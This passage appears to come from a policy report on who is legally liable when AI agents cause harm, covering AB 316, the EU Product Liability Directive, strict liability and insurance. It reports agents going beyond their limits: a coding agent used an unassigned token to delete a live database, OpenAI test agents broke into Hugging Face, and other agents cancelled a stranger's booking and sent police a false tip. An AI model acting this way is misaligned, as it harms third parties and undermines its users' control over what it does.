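Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

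Evaluators inside the laboratories would be the most useful of these measures against harm without misuse. They could examine models before release, as well as models a company never plans to sell. At OpenAI, they might have connected the messages one team saw in May with the security alert in June. They would have needed access to security records and the authority to raise an alarm outside the company. The waiting period would have helped less, because the Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its models, not while it was using them to build new ones.

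Like Australia's planned law, Amodei's outline is for frontier developers, so it would place no duties on a company like PocketOS.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because new rules would burden Anthropic less than a smaller competitor, and a waiting period could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. But the same rules would let the government block Anthropic's own training, which the company would be unlikely to request purely for commercial advantage. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does with some of its duties, and by having evaluators answer to the government instead of the companies.

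Trump has moved between dismissing the danger and accepting some limits. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

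His concern about China applies most strongly to the waiting period. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up much of the American lead unless China agreed to a similar one. The concern is a much weaker objection to incident reporting or better containment of test agents, which would take some staff time and computing power but would not require a company to stop developing its models.

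## Who is liable when an authorised agent does harm

Fines do not compensate the people an AI agent has harmed, so those people usually need to bring a civil claim. The agent has no money and no standing in law, so they have to sue a person or company, such as the agent's user, its deployer, the provider of its model or the business that hosted the damaged system. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

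A liability claim also requires a loss. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent left the forms incomplete and the tip ended up as spam, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, so there was little loss to claim for. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents and help affected organisations repair any damage. This may help victims faster than a lawsuit would, but it does not entitle them to compensation for lost business.

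### Contract

Someone who sues for breach of contract must prove that the other side made a promise, broke it and so caused a loss. The obstacle is usually the contract's terms, because software suppliers commonly promise little about results and cap what they will pay, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $50 a month for a coding agent could recover at most $600, even if the agent destroyed $100,000 worth of work. Courts tend to enforce these caps between businesses, although many countries restrict them in consumer contracts or in cases of serious fault.

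Some suppliers go further than capping their liability. The American bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

A contractual cap on liability binds only the people who agreed to it. The Melbourne gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list had no contract with the agent's user, Andrew Bird, or with Anthropic. The customer therefore could not sue either of them for breach of contract, but the cap would not limit any other claim against them.

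### Negligence

Strangers usually have to rely on negligence. In common-law countries the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes.

Foreseeability is often the hardest part to prove against a developer. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that an agent would cancel one particular stranger's gym class. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee that agents will sometimes misbehave. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but says it does not help a court divide fault between user and developer.

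Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect this greater foreseeability to help future claimants if agents hack other organisations more often. A developer that now tests hacking agents while they have any route to the internet would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss when the claimant had no dealings with the defendant. Jake Moffatt could recover his loss from Air Canada because he was its customer and had relied on its chatbot.

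### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In the older legal sense, an "agent" is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. Contracts that the agent makes with authority bind the principal, and employers must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Software is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything, so the law generally treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

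Because the law does not treat software as a person, a company cannot disown its AI agent as an independent actor. The same rule makes some claims harder for victims to prove. A customer injured by a careless delivery driver can sue the driver's employer without showing that the employer was careless. Software cannot be negligent, so someone harmed by an AI agent has to show that a person was at fault, for example by granting the agent too much access or ignoring a warning.

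Contracts made by AI agents raise a separate problem. If a human assistant had committed Sebastian Heyneman to the Davos sponsorship, the Swiss businessman could have argued that the assistant had apparent authority, meaning that Heyneman's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the assistant could commit him. The businessman might make the same argument about software that Heyneman had set up to negotiate in his name. Heyneman could reply that a reasonable person would have checked before relying on such a large promise made overnight.

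### California's AB 316

In California, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a claimant cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The rule comes from AB 316, which passed its final State Assembly vote 78 to 0 and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

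The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Claimants still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, because the ban does not create a new right to sue. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company therefore cannot deny responsibility on the ground that the agent made its own decision, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that decision. The two arguments are similar, so courts will probably have to work out how to distinguish them.

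AB 316 covers users as well as developers. If Bird's gym had been in California and the removed customer had sued him, he could not have defended himself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May from 9 December, which still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

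A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the model's provider can be liable as a component manufacturer, alongside the company that sells the agent. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

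Because developers hold most of the evidence, the directive also lets a court order the company to disclose what it has once a claim is plausible. If the company does not comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

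A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. For software that the manufacturer keeps updating, that period lasts as long as it controls the product, so a company could not rely only on what experts knew when it launched the agent.

The limits on claims matter more for agents than these rules of proof:

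- **Who can claim:** only natural persons, meaning human beings. A company cannot.
- **Injury:** death and personal injury count, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- **Property:** damage counts unless the owner used the property exclusively for professional purposes.
- **Data:** destruction or corruption counts only if the data is not used for professional purposes.

If an agent wiped a laptop that held family photographs and a freelancer's client files, the owner could claim under these rules for the photographs but not for the files. The law professor whose agent deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes would probably get nothing. The rules also exclude purely financial losses, so they would not cover an unwanted purchase like the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought.

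The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That might protect the volunteers behind a free agent program, but not a company that sells the model it uses. A developer is exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a claim over an internal research model would be difficult.

### The PocketOS loss worked through

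PocketOS lost its live database when a coding agent found a token and used it to delete storage at Railway. Railway recovered the data two days later, so PocketOS's damages would mainly be staff time, refunds and any customers it lost. The table lists the claims PocketOS could try under American law.

| Defendant | PocketOS's argument | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's maker | The tool let an agent run a destructive command without approval | The contract caps liability, and PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it |
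| Anthropic | The model was prone to using credentials that nobody had given it for the task | The loss was purely financial, and others controlled the tool and the token |
| Railway | The interface deleted live storage without confirmation, and the backups went with it | The token was valid, customers could choose narrower ones, and the contract caps liability |

The claim against Railway looks the strongest. Customers who deleted something on its website already had 48 hours to undo it, so Railway evidently knew of a cheap safeguard and had not applied it to requests from programs. Railway later added the same delay for those requests, but that would help PocketOS less, because American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault.

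PocketOS could support a claim against Anthropic by citing the same model's 8.2% failure rate on a test of destructive actions, which would help show that the harm was foreseeable. But Anthropic could answer that a known failure rate is a reason for customers to limit what the model can access.

PocketOS's own mistakes would reduce any award for negligence. If a California court found a loss of $50,000 and held PocketOS 60% at fault, the suppliers would owe a combined $20,000, or less if their liability caps applied. Under AB 316, Cursor's maker and Anthropic could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but they could still argue that PocketOS was at fault.

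The car rental firms would turn first to their contracts with PocketOS. In California, PocketOS could not blame the agent either, because it had used the AI. Drivers who arrived to find no booking could ask the rental firm for a refund or the extra cost of another car. If the firm had to pay its customers in full but PocketOS's contract capped what the firm could recover, the firm would bear the difference.

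The EU directive would not have helped PocketOS, the rental firms or the drivers. It compensates only natural persons, which excludes PocketOS and the many rental firms that are companies. A sole trader is a natural person but could not have claimed for the bookings, because they were professional data. The drivers lost time and money, which the directive covers only when the loss results from an injury or from damage to property or private data.

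### Intrusion without a guilty person

Criminal law has a different gap, because intrusion offences usually require a person to have known about or intended the access. If an agent breaks into a computer unprompted, the prohibited act has occurred, but nobody may have had the required knowledge or intent.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, describes liability as fairly straightforward when a user tells an agent to hack, because the agent is then only a tool. If the user's instruction is vague, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable the intrusion was. A company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents get results could be guilty through "willful blindness", which courts can treat as knowledge. An intrusion that neither developer nor operator anticipated is the hardest to prosecute,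 though ignored warnings, disabled safeguards or excessive permissions would make it easier.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at another firm, Ballard Spahr, are more confident that a company could face charges. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a provision that covers recklessly causing damage, and argue that running a hacking model with its safeguards off could be reckless. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor who showed that the damage was reckless would still have to prove that a person intended the access.

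Their two precedents do not close this gap, because in both cases people chose to send the software to other people's machines, which nobody at OpenAI had done. The first is the conviction over the Morris worm. The second is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in which the carmaker sent customers' vehicles a software update that caused unintended damage. Courts have begun to consider the statute in civil cases about AI agents, but at the end of July 2026 Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case over autonomous hacking by an AI agent.

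An executive order of June 2026 tells federal prosecutors to prioritise hacking that involves AI, but an order cannot change what the statute requires them to prove. OpenAI would be most exposed for restarting its test within days of agents taking over one of its own services. That shows it knew of a danger, but not that it knew agents would enter Hugging Face. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid this difficulty because liability would depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps.

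### The first court cases

The closest American ruling came in a civil case brought partly under the same statute. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, a court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued a preliminary injunction. At the end of July 2026, the injunction was on hold during an appeal.

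The ruling suggests that a user's consent is not enough if the website's owner has expressly refused access. It also gives owners a practical way to show that a company knew it lacked permission, because a company that has received a clear refusal cannot easily call later visits accidental. But Perplexity's agent was doing what its users wanted, so the case does not settle who is liable when an agent exceeds its user's instructions.

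A lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to that question. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued over the Hugging Face intrusion under California's computer crime law, which also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on AB 316 to rule out the argument that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

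AB 316 may not be enough for LASST to win. The computer crime law covers a defendant who "knowingly" accesses a system or causes access to it, and AB 316 bars a defence but does not prove knowledge. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. There is good evidence that staff knew about earlier misbehaviour, but not that they knew of this intrusion while it was happening. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

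Hugging Face would be the more natural claimant. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants AI companies to be accountable for such mistakes but said the company would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*. Some observers doubt that state consumer law applies to internal tests of a model that was never for sale, according to MLex (2026).

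### Dividing fault by how people and agents interact

*Acting with AI* proposes that courts use the agent's log to divide the fault. They would identify the step that did the harm and ask how it related to what the user wanted. Yao matches each kind of relationship to an existing legal rule:

| Relationship | Closest existing rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The developer is liable if the tool is defective |
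| The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility | The developer or deployer may be liable for giving the agent dangerous powers without limits |
| The AI gives advice and a person acts on it | A professional relying on a consultant | The person must check the advice, but the developer may be liable if the system hid its uncertainty |
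| The agent replaces the user's goal with another | An employee on a "frolic", so far outside the job that the employer is not liable | The developer is strictly liable for a defective design |

The PocketOS deletion would fall in the second row, since the agent was trying to fix a problem in its task. The Davos sponsorship would too, though under Yao's scheme a user who had knowingly given the agent full authority to sign contracts would share the blame.

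Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from this. An agent would have to get confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect a third party. It would also have to show how certain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the logs were missing, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

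This approach would handle the gym case fairly well. The agent should have asked Bird before cancelling a stranger's reservation. If Bird had agreed, he would have been responsible for the result.

The comparison with a contractor is less convincing. A client can avoid liability for a builder's methods partly because the victim can sue the builder. Nobody can sue software, so the victim must turn to a developer, who may be a volunteer with no money. The boundary between a means and a new goal is also unclear. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh may have been trying to get its code accepted, or it may have adopted a new aim of punishing him. Yao treats this as a mixed case, but the choice between these two readings could determine whether the agent's owner pays anything.

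Yao also acknowledges that people may approve confirmation requests by habit, and that the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs. Nobody has yet tested the scheme against a body of decided cases.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would make much of this inquiry unnecessary. Kahn compares it to the rule for dangerous animals. In many places, the owner of a tiger must pay anyone it injures, however carefully the owner kept it. American law applies similar rules to "ultrahazardous" activities. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure.

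The main advantage of strict liability is that victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model or a company. Developers would also have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, even if a court would not have required it. Yao prefers to keep fault in the analysis but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is unavailable.

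The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and wants the rules to cover testing and development, which the Product Liability Directive largely leaves out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

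Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer to people seeking compensation, because they do not receive the fines imposed under the Act. Kahn objects on more practical grounds that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers to compete with their customers. A developer cannot recall or monitor a model that anyone can download, so liability for every copy could end such releases. A developer that must pay for its customers' accidents may also prefer to do the customers' work itself.

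Strict liability would suit some activities better than others. It suits hacking tests run with the safeguards off, because few companies run them and they put strangers at risk for the developer's benefit. It suits ordinary office agents less well, because deployers decide what those agents can access. If Anthropic had to pay for every deleted database, its customers would have less reason to keep access tokens out of forgotten files, unless courts reduced awards to careless customers.

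### Insurance

A successful claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Insurance can spread the cost. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that ask for confirmation and keep reliable logs. Without such conditions, insured companies might take less care.

Whether an existing insurance policy pays depends on its wording. An insurer may exclude losses from AI. Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy that covers only attacks might not pay when a company's own agent deletes its database with a valid token. Liability cover might pay for damage to other people's systems but not for the company's own losses. A company in PocketOS's position would need cover for both kinds of loss.
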